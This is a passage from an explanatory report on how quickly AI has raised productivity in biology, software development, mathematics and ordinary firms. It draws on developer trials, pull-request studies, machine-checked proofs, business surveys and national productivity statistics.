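With a coefficient of 0.5, a millionfold increase in mouse data is worth only a thousandfold increase in human data. Green says his mathematics may be wrong, but his conclusion doesn't depend on the exact formula. A slightly more realistic stand-in for the human body could be worth more than a vast number of extra experiments on a poor one. He therefore expects the shortage of good stand-ins to be the main limit on medical progress for the next few decades, and he wants researchers to grow more realistic human tissue in the laboratory.

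In *The new era of predictive biology*, Jacob Kimmel (2026) makes a more modest case for prediction, calling it distinct from older kinds of biology but not superior to them. Finding the 100-letter DNA sequence that best switches on a gene by testing every possible one would take about 10⁶⁰ experiments. Biologists usually start from a sequence that works and try small changes, so they may never get near the best one. A model trained on thousands of random sequences can search much more widely, and biologists then have to test only its best suggestions in the laboratory.

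Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the boldest forecast in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", predicting that AI will compress the progress biologists would have made in 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10. He counts those years from the arrival of "powerful AI", by which he means systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, so he is forecasting how long the progress will take once such systems exist, not when they will exist. He thinks more than half of biology's progress comes from widely useful tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that AI could help invent many more of them.

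In *Levers for Biological Progress*, Niko McCarty replies that slow experiments and poor measurements hold biology back more than a shortage of intelligence does. Most experiments in molecular biology require copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, which takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. Even in *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, hundreds of genes have no known function. Biologists generally have to try a plant gene in *E. coli* to find out whether it will make a working protein there. McCarty accepts that AI will speed up biology, but he thinks researchers first need quicker experiments and better data, partly because AI models have to learn from both.

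As McCarty notes, Amodei acknowledges these limits, so the two differ mainly over how many experiments a discovery needs. Suppose a discovery takes ten rounds of experiments that last a month each. Faster thinking between rounds saves almost no time. But if an AI system chooses experiments well enough to need only three rounds, the discovery takes three months instead of ten. Nobody yet knows how many rounds good choices can save in a subject as messy as human disease.

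Trials are a harder problem for Amodei's forecast. If they take seven years, a period of five to ten years has room for only one generation of drugs, and researchers couldn't use what they learn from one generation to design the next. Amodei's answer is that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so it takes a large study to tell whether they work at all. The usual rule of thumb for the size of a trial supports him:

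patients needed in each group ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the drug's average benefit divided by the normal spread between patients (the standard deviation). A trial of a weak drug with d = 0.2 needs about 400 patients in each group, while a trial of one with d = 0.8 needs about 25. A smaller trial can finish recruiting sooner.

Even a very effective drug can't always be tested quickly. The first Covid-19 vaccines went from design to authorisation in under a year, partly because they worked very well and partly because so many people were catching the disease that the trials produced results quickly. Alzheimer's disease develops over decades, so a drug meant to prevent it would need a long trial even if it worked perfectly, unless regulators accepted an earlier sign of success, such as a change in the blood. Finding rare side effects also takes large numbers of patients, however well the drug works.

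Yudkowsky's remark that everything after a vaccine's design is "bureaucratic time" is therefore only partly right. Officials can review results faster, as the FDA has done, and governments can pay for trials to overlap. But much of the remaining time is spent waiting to see how the vaccine affects people in the trials.

AI's contribution can be hard to measure even before any trial begins. Suppose a laboratory studies an enzyme for four years, then shares its findings with an AI system that helps work out what the enzyme does. Counting only the time after the AI became involved would leave out those four years. Measuring how much time the AI saved would require estimating how much longer the laboratory would have needed without it.

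## Software and mathematics

Researchers can find out how long work would have taken without AI by letting people use it on some tasks and forbidding it on others. They have done this most often with programmers. Software is also easier to check than medicine, because a developer can run a program and see within seconds whether it passes its tests. In mathematics, a computer can now check a whole proof. In both fields, AI went from weak to useful within a few years, and people have since struggled to keep up with its output.

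### When AI became worth using for code

The first trials used small, self-contained tasks. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes one in which programmers had to write a simple web server as fast as they could, some of them with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers with AI finished 21 to 56% faster across three such experiments.

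*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI speeds up developers who are changing large programs they already know well. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the study. Between February and June 2025, sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. People can therefore use a tool willingly before it makes them faster, so usage figures are a poor way to date a threshold.

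In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the first (METR 2026). The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals include slowdowns of up to 9%. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% said they were leaving out tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once (systems that carry out a task over many steps on their own) found it hard to say how long any one task took.

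For example, suppose a developer has eight ten-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, and two twenty-hour tasks on which it saves 90%. AI cuts her total from 120 hours to 80, a saving of a third. If she keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 5%.

For experienced developers on mature projects, AI probably crossed the threshold between mid-2025 and early 2026. The evidence is weak, because developers' reluctance to give up AI shows only that they believe it helps, and in 2025 they were wrong about that. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Respondents also thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding that AI slowed other developers down. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps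 because they had that trial in mind.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year, which he would measure by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check before merging it into the main program.

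He and colleagues followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other things also changed at the company, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues whose use of AI did not change in the same months. This lowered the estimated increase to 1.46 times. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept growing as they used it more.

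Developers chose when to start, so even the lower figure may not be entirely due to AI. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so engineers who had to produce more pull requests do not seem to have just split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests. The gain was 44% in projects started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This fits the slowdown that Becker and colleagues found on mature projects.

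The company took ten months to nearly double its output of pull requests. That is far quicker than the five to seven years large firms needed to get the full benefit of computers, but a pull request is only a step towards a product. He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because this company was keen on AI and did not limit what developers spent on it. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer.

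### From writing code to reviewing it

The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to read. The company coped mostly by letting AI do more of the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
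| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Review became a bottleneck task after the order to double output, as pull requests made with AI took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than comparable ones made without it.

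Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. The code could still contain unnoticed defects, and people were less likely to find them because they were now reading less of it.

Evidence from other organisations is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-made ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when each contributor's rate is weighted by their contribution, so a few contributors who submit many AI-made changes may account for most of it. Review is rarer still in volunteer projects, where *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests people had made with AI received no outside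 review or comment.

### From more code to more users

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked AI's effect through to finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. By 2026 many people who appeared not to use AI were using it privately, so the researchers matched each adopter with someone who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside a person, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version packaged for users.

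| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without these tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The increases also get smaller from code to releases when counting only agents that work alongside a person, which raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

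Demirer and colleagues explain this by how poorly AI's output substitutes for human effort at the next stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that the two must go together in fixed proportions. With equal weights, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, the formula for one stage is

output = ((a⁻³ + h⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

where a is the work coming from the previous stage and h is human effort, both starting at 1. If AI doubles a, output rises by 21%. If AI makes a unlimited, output rises by only 26%. When that output passes to another stage where people work no faster, the rise shrinks to 10%. Software therefore seems to be more tightly constrained than the earlier harmonic-mean example, which has an elasticity of 0.5.

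Released software also needs users. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. Releases of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store, but total use of apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people need time to find the good ones, and it isn't possible to tell which from the data.

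The marketplaces leave out software that companies write for themselves, for which finding users is less of a problem. The study's only measures of quality, ratings and downloads, are also indirect.

An estimate for programming as a whole is much lower. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States. They concluded that this had raised the amount of code people contributed online by 3.6%. The 180% figure is for people who had adopted AI tools, including the newest agents.

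### Mathematics, from test problems to open ones

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level math problems whose answers a computer can check. When the research group Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on those 43 problems, according to an article QbitAI published that month, "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" The two scores are for different versions of the test, but the corrections alone can't explain such a large rise.

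AI was solving open problems before it reached that score. *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (Shein, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can be the same distance apart. Nine mathematicians checked the proof, according to Tech Jack Solutions.

OpenAI turned to open problems after its models had reached the top of its existing tests, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. It gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and on 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results, far too many for a team of nine to check. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63%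 of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the papers. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument and affected the other two, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

### What a machine-checked proof shows

Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it, and they skip steps that any expert would accept. A formal proof includes every step. To prove formally that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician has to write the numbers as 2a and 2b, cite the rule that turns 2a + 2b into 2(a + b), and cite the definition of an even number. A small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the rules and the earlier steps. The most widely used system for this is Lean, a programming language for proofs.

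Translating a proof into a formal language such as Lean used to take experts years. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a group of AI agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. By November its researchers could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The startup Axiom Math has since formalised a classification theorem whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages, and says that in doing so it found 96 small, correctable errors that human readers had missed in 47 published papers.

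A proof checker such as Lean only confirms that an argument proves the statement in the Lean file. Someone still has to check that this statement matches the famous problem it is meant to express. Suppose someone carelessly translates a conjecture about "every number greater than 5" as one about "every number greater than 5 and less than 5". No such numbers exist, so any claim about them is automatically true, and Lean will accept a trivial proof. Lean also lets authors mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry" and carry on, so reviewers have to look for those gaps too, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains.

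The written paper may not match the Lean file either. In September, OpenAI announced a solution, with a Lean proof, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean proof follow different arguments, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

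### What mathematicians have checked

Leech and colleagues count a complete Lean proof for 42% of OpenAI's October results, while Quanta Magazine says about a third. When Leech and colleagues published their count on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. Mathematicians have to check the remaining results by reading the papers, some of which are very hard to read. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) quotes a senior colleague of its author, who said that if he had received one of them as a journal editor, it "would have gone straight into the bin".

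A formal proof can be checked quickly when a shared library already contains the statement being proved. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed the proof with Anthropic's Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. Two organisations that support Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified it the next day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, so software could compare it with the one in Alpöge's proof, and several independent checkers tested the proof.

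A result in mathematical physics took longer to check. OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. A committee of five physicists spent about two weeks checking that roughly a million lines of Lean dealt with the right problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

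James Maynard, who won the Fields Medal for work on prime numbers, said that no human yet fully understood the Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. By early December, the institute that offers $1 million for a solution had not decided whether to award the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

How much this limits mathematicians depends on what they need. A mathematician who only needs to know that a theorem is true can rely on a certified Lean proof without reading it, but one who wants to apply its method to another problem has to understand it. Without a Lean proof, even the first mathematician has to read the paper or risk relying on a false result. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had spared him some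 technical difficulties, but nobody had finished checking it and he did not know whether anyone understood it. Unchecked results can also build on one another. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI's answer to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem relies on two other new, unconfirmed results from the same release.

### Whether a benchmark can locate a threshold

FrontierMath has no agreed score at which AI counts as good enough, whereas protein structure prediction had a threshold of 90. AI was clearly not ready to do research on its own when it scored 5%, and it could clearly do some by the time it scored 97.6%. But it had disproved Erdős's conjecture months before reaching 97.6%, and nobody could have predicted from the scores when that would happen.

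A near-perfect score on FrontierMath doesn't mean that AI can solve most open problems either. The 372 groups of results come from about 4,000 problems, a ratio of roughly 9%. This isn't an exact success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, and the model that produced them may not be the one that took the test. FrontierMath tests whether a model gets the right answer, but mathematicians also need an argument they can follow.

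Programming has no single threshold at which AI becomes useful. AI made people faster at small, separate tasks by 2023, yet more capable tools slowed experienced developers on mature projects in 2025. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the gain in older projects was still uncertain in April 2026. A benchmark of short, self-contained problems would have dated the threshold too early for much of this work. Such scores are more useful as a warning, because a jump from 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months suggests that many real uses are about to cross their thresholds, although it doesn't show which ones.

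### Where answers are harder to check

Software developers took up AI quickly. At the company Demirer and colleagues studied, AI went from writing almost none of the pull requests to about 90% within roughly a year. Developers already had the equipment and could easily test the code and undo a bad change. The researchers warn that software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI, so their figures may not hold outside it.

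Few jobs have anything like a test suite or a proof checker. A manager who follows bad advice on strategy may not find out for years, and may never know whether the advice was to blame. If people in such fields insist on checking everything themselves, the time this takes should slow the adoption of AI.

Employers may not insist on checking AI's work, though. When reviewers at the software company could not keep up, the company accepted less human review. Other employers could do the same. AI could then spread quickly through work that nobody can check well, and its errors could take years to surface. Uptake probably depends on who suffers the consequences of a mistake as well as how easy the mistake is to find. A hospital that has to answer for a wrong dose has good reason to wait for a reliable check, while a company that wants fifty versions of an advertisement can start using AI immediately.

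## AI in ordinary firms since 2022

AI has spread more slowly among most employers than among software companies. About a quarter of American firms told the US Census Bureau in October 2026 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks. Other recent surveys give figures as high as 88% because they cover different people and different kinds of use.

### The Census series

When the Census Bureau first asked about AI, in September 2023, 3.7% of firms said they had used it to produce goods or services. The share had reached about 10% by late 2025, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI in any business function, including marketing and bookkeeping, and the share jumped. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, it was 17.3% that month and 24.6% in early October 2026. Among health care firms, which have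 a reputation for slowness, it rose from 18.1% to 27.6%.

The jump in reported AI use in November 2025 came mostly from the new survey wording, and its size varied by industry. Reported use in manufacturing rose from about 5% to about 12%, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Many manufacturers were presumably using AI in the office but not on the factory floor.

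The old question also caused a false alarm in September 2025, when a widely shared chart seemed to show large companies giving up on AI, with use falling from about 14% to 12% in two months. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, redrew the chart a year later. Under the new question, use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

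The question's wording changed again on 19 October 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that in the next results the share of firms answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, while the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. Among firms that answered yes or no, the share answering yes rose slightly, from 27% to 28%. The new name may have confused respondents, but nobody has established this.

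Firms have become good at predicting their own AI use a few months ahead. In late 2023, they expected AI use to grow much faster than it did, according to a US government study described by TechInformed. But in late 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

If adoption kept growing by about eight percentage points a year, as it did over the past year, half of American firms would be using AI by late 2029. New technologies seldom spread at a constant rate, but the OECD's forecast for its member countries is similar. Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* reports that the OECD expects about 45% of firms, and over 80% of large ones, to use AI by 2030.

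### Trying AI, using it and changing the work

Surveys of firms and surveys of workers can find very different rates of AI use in the same economy. Suppose a town's only employers are 99 shops with ten workers each and a hospital with 1,010. If the hospital and nine of the shops use AI, then 10% of employers use it, but they employ 55% of the town's workers. If a fifth of those workers use AI themselves, 11% of all the town's workers do.

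Allen compares three American surveys from the end of 2025. In the Census survey, 18% of firms used AI. In a household survey, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and a survey of executives implied that 78% of the workforce had an employer that used AI. Allen thinks the results differ mainly because large firms use AI more and employ most people. That can't be the whole reason, because weighting the Census answers by employment gives only 32% (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026). Census respondents may think the question refers to substantial use, and executives may feel some pressure to say that their firm uses AI.

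Surveys of workers and surveys of firms can rank regions by AI use in opposite order. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* that American workers report more AI use than European workers, while American firms report less than European firms.

Figures for AI use also fall quickly as survey questions become more demanding. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports on how often small businesses use AI, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's economic database, FRED, tracks the hours that workers say they save. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a survey of 2,473 business owners who had attended a Goldman Sachs training programme and are probably keener on new methods than most.

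| What counts as use | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The business has tried AI | 88% of small businesses | PYMNTS |
| It uses AI at least occasionally | 74% | PYMNTS |
| It uses AI frequently | 44% | PYMNTS |
| A worker used generative AI for work last week | 35% of workers, November 2025 | Allen |
| A worker used it every day last week | 12% of workers | Allen |
| The business has fully integrated AI into its core operations | 15% of programme graduates | The Tribune |
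| Working time that generative AI saved | 2.2% of all hours, early 2026 | FRED |

A saving of 2.2% is about 50 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over everyone with a job, including people who never use AI.

AI use is also limited within most jobs. According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who do them.

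Payment records should be stronger evidence than surveys, but their value depends on which firms they cover. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. The data appear to come from Ramp, which supplies payment cards and spending software, and its customers are unlikely to be typical businesses.

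### As fast as the personal computer

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run the household survey behind several of these figures. Their 2024 paper, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, compared generative AI with the personal computer and the internet, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. Workers had adopted generative AI about as fast as the personal computer. When home use was included, it had spread faster than either earlier technology. A year later, *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* put overall use at 54.6% of adults under 65, up ten percentage points.

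This comparison is weaker evidence for a short lag than it appears. In the 1980s an employer had to buy each worker an expensive computer, whereas a chatbot runs on the computer the worker already has. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, give this and AI's ease of use as reasons for its quick spread. The personal computer also spread through workplaces at about this speed, long before American productivity growth picked up.

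### How economists estimate adoption lags

The best-known long-run estimates come from Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). They studied fifteen technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries and found that countries began using a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The lag was shorter for newer technologies, averaging over a century for steam and motor ships and about fifteen years for personal computers.

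Records rarely show when a country first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn infer the date from the shape of the later growth curve. Use grows fastest just after a technology arrives and then slows. Much simplified, once they remove the growth due to the economy and to steady technical progress,

growth of use in year t = k / (t − T)

where T is the year of arrival and k is a constant. Suppose use of tractors grew by 10% in 1990 and 5% in 2000. Growth halved, so t − T must have doubled, which puts T at 1980. If the tractor in this example dates from 1900, the lag is 80 years.

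Comin and Hobijn measure the lag from invention to first use, so it includes years when the technology was too poor or too expensive to be worth having, and it ends long before any large economic effect. By this measure, the American lag for generative AI is already over. How intensively firms will use it is still an open question, and the record of past technologies is less encouraging on intensity than on arrival. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that, over two centuries, the gap between rich and poor countries had narrowed in arrival dates but widened in intensity of use.

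In *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, Aakash Kalyani, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured how new technologies spread within the United States. They found phrases that were new in patents and later common in companies' earnings calls, then tracked them in job advertisements. Jobs involving a new technology start out in a few places and need highly skilled people. These jobs take around 50 years to spread fully across the country, with skill requirements falling as they spread. Full geographic spread is a demanding standard, since a technology can transform the national economy well before every region is hiring for it.

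### What firms report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI, but about nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week.

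They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under 0.5% a year. They also expected it to cut employment by 0.7%, whereas employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

In August 2026, McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, reported that 40% of respondents from firms with over $1 billion in revenue said their firm was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller firms, the share stayed at 22%. Diario TI's *Impacto financiero de la IA* reports that 80% of the survey's respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% credited it with any effect on operating profit, almost the same share as in 2025.

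The total effect could have grown even though the figure stayed at 37%, because a firm whose gain grew from 1% of profit to 10% would count once in both years. However, only 6% of respondents worked at firms that attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant. Those firms redesigned whole processes more often than others did, but they may also be better run, and the survey can't separate the effect of redesign from that of better management.

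Better evidence of early losses comes from American factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (Kristina McElheran and colleagues, 2025) uses Census records of tens of thousands of manufacturing firms from 2017 and 2021. Productivity was about 1.3 percentage points lower at firms that adopted AI. Adjusting for differences between adopters and non-adopters raised the estimated loss to as much as 60 points, which is hard to take literally. Older firms lost the most, partly because they made less use of established management practices. Among firms that survived, early adopters later grew faster than their peers.

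The productivity J-curve predicts this dip and recovery. This evidence fits the theory better than most because it shows both stages, but the later gains exclude firms that failed along the way. The firms also used older kinds of AI, such as systems that inspect parts by camera or predict when a machine will break. An office that gives its staff a chatbot has much less to reorganize, so both its dip and its later gain may be smaller.

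### Jobs and pay

The most precise evidence on workers comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in eleven occupations that AI could plausibly affect, including accountants, teachers and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared workers who used chatbots with those who did not, before and after ChatGPT's release. Users saved about 3% of their working time. The effect on pay and recorded hours was close to zero. The first version of the paper ruled out effects larger than 1%, and a revised version with a longer follow-up ruled out effects larger than 2% after two years.

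The Danish result comes from a country with strong unions and from the AI tools of 2023 and 2024, so it is weak evidence about the agents of 2026. But it shows that a tool can spread widely, with employers encouraging it, while pay barely changes.

The results are similar for American firms. Tabarrok reports that 95.7% of firms in the Census survey of late 2025 and early 2026 said AI had not changed their total employment over six months, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found no clear link between an industry's use of AI and changes in its employment in either Europe or the United States.

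Young workers may be an exception. Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen have reported since 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen behind that of their peers. Higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring could explain part of the gap, but it remains when they compare workers within the same firm.

Both findings can be right if firms adjust to AI by not hiring. In the PYMNTS survey, small businesses were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire because of AI as to have laid somebody off. A firm that decides not to replace a junior clerk might well tell the Census Bureau that AI had no effect on employment, and the person it would have hired was never on its payroll.

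### National productivity

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that AI's gains had begun to appear in national statistics. He estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the previous decade's average of 1.4%. His evidence included revised figures that showed fewer new jobs while output stayed strong. He suggested that firms were moving from the costly early part of the J-curve to the part where investment pays off.

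Workers' reports of saved time give a rough idea of how much of the rise in productivity growth AI could explain. In FRED's series, the time saved grew from 1.6% of all working hours in early 2025 to 2.2% in early 2026. If workers turned every extra saved minute into output, this would have added a little over half a percentage point to productivity growth that year, about 40% of the 1.3-point rise that Brynjolfsson described.

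The true share could be lower, because people may spend the saved time on longer breaks or on work of little value. Executives' answers also suggest a lower share. *Парадоксът на 2026*, a Bulgarian news article, reports that an October 2026 revision of the executive survey covers seven countries and puts AI's contribution at only 0.2% a year over the past three years. The true share could also be higher, because the time saved doesn't include work that an agent does overnight and that nobody would otherwise have done.

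One year of strong productivity growth is weak evidence that AI is making firms more productive, because the figures are volatile and statisticians revise them for years. Growth can also rise because firms buy more equipment, or because they stop hiring and ask more of the staff they have. Spending on data centres adds to output today too, whether or not anyone ever makes good use of the computers inside.

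### Slow firms or weak models

Small measured effects have two obvious explanations. Firms may be slow to reorganise around models that are already good enough, as many factories were slow to adapt to electric motors. Or the models may not yet be good enough for most work, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues. If firms are the obstacle, better models will not help much for years, but if the models are the obstacle, the effects could come soon after they gain the missing abilities.

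Differences in AI use between firms support the first explanation, because all firms can buy the same models at the same time. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger and more productive firms use AI more. *Mind the Gap* finds that use rises with the quality of personnel management and with active encouragement from the employer. Appel and colleagues suggest that the cost of organizing records may keep some firms from using AI in complex ways.

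The smallest firms fit this explanation poorly. If organisation is the main obstacle, a business with three people should adopt AI quickly, because it has no departments to merge and no committee to persuade. In Willison's chart, 23.3% of firms with one to four employees use AI, slightly more than the 21.1% of firms with five to nine, but far below the 40.7% of the largest. Many tiny firms are plumbers, hairdressers and cafés, where current AI has little use, and this supports the second explanation.

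If firms quickly took up each better model without changing in other ways, that would be stronger evidence that weak models were the obstacle. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026) provides some evidence of this. It followed business customers through three model releases between April and September. From April to late November, too short a time for most firms to reorganise much, weekly requests to OpenAI's large reasoning models grew 3.5-fold per active user, while all requests grew 1.4-fold.

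However, OpenAI sells these requests, and their number doesn't measure how much work gets done, because an agent can send dozens while working on one task. The company also compared 19 types of department, such as engineering and marketing, to see whether use grew faster where the new model had improved more on a test of professional tasks. The correlation was 0.34, so improvement on the test accounts for about 12% of the variation in growth. With only 19 departments, the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.7.

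Even a clear rise in use can be hard to explain. Appel and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which people handed Claude a complete task grew from 27% to 39% in eight months. They point out that the models had improved, but users had also had time to learn what to delegate. Tracking a single new feature removes some of this ambiguity. After Anthropic added web search, searches of databases and similar sources rose from 0.03% to 0.49% of conversations, still a tiny share.

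The timing of the surveys favours the second explanation for the period they cover. An executive looking back over three years in early 2026 was mostly describing chatbots that could draft an email but could not be trusted with a day's work. Both explanations predict "no effect" for those tools. The flat profit figure in McKinsey's survey is slightly more informative, because respondents answered in May and June 2026, when large firms were already expanding their use of agents. But many had been doing so for less than a year, and large firms once needed far longer than that to get the full benefit of computers.

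An experiment could separate the explanations. Suppose an insurer has 400 similar offices and divides them at random into four groups. Half of the offices get a new model while the rest keep the old one, and half of each set also get help to redesign their work. The gains in output per hour might look like this, with invented numbers:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Work unchanged | 2% | 3% |
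| Work redesigned | 4% | 15% |

In the table, neither the new AI model nor the redesign helps much without the other, as Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model of makers and users predicts. If either change alone had raised output by 14%, we could have said whether the old AI model or the organisation was the obstacle. An insurer that tried only the new AI model would conclude that AI was overrated, and one that redesigned its offices a year too early would conclude that redesign was overrated.

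## AI research carried out by AI

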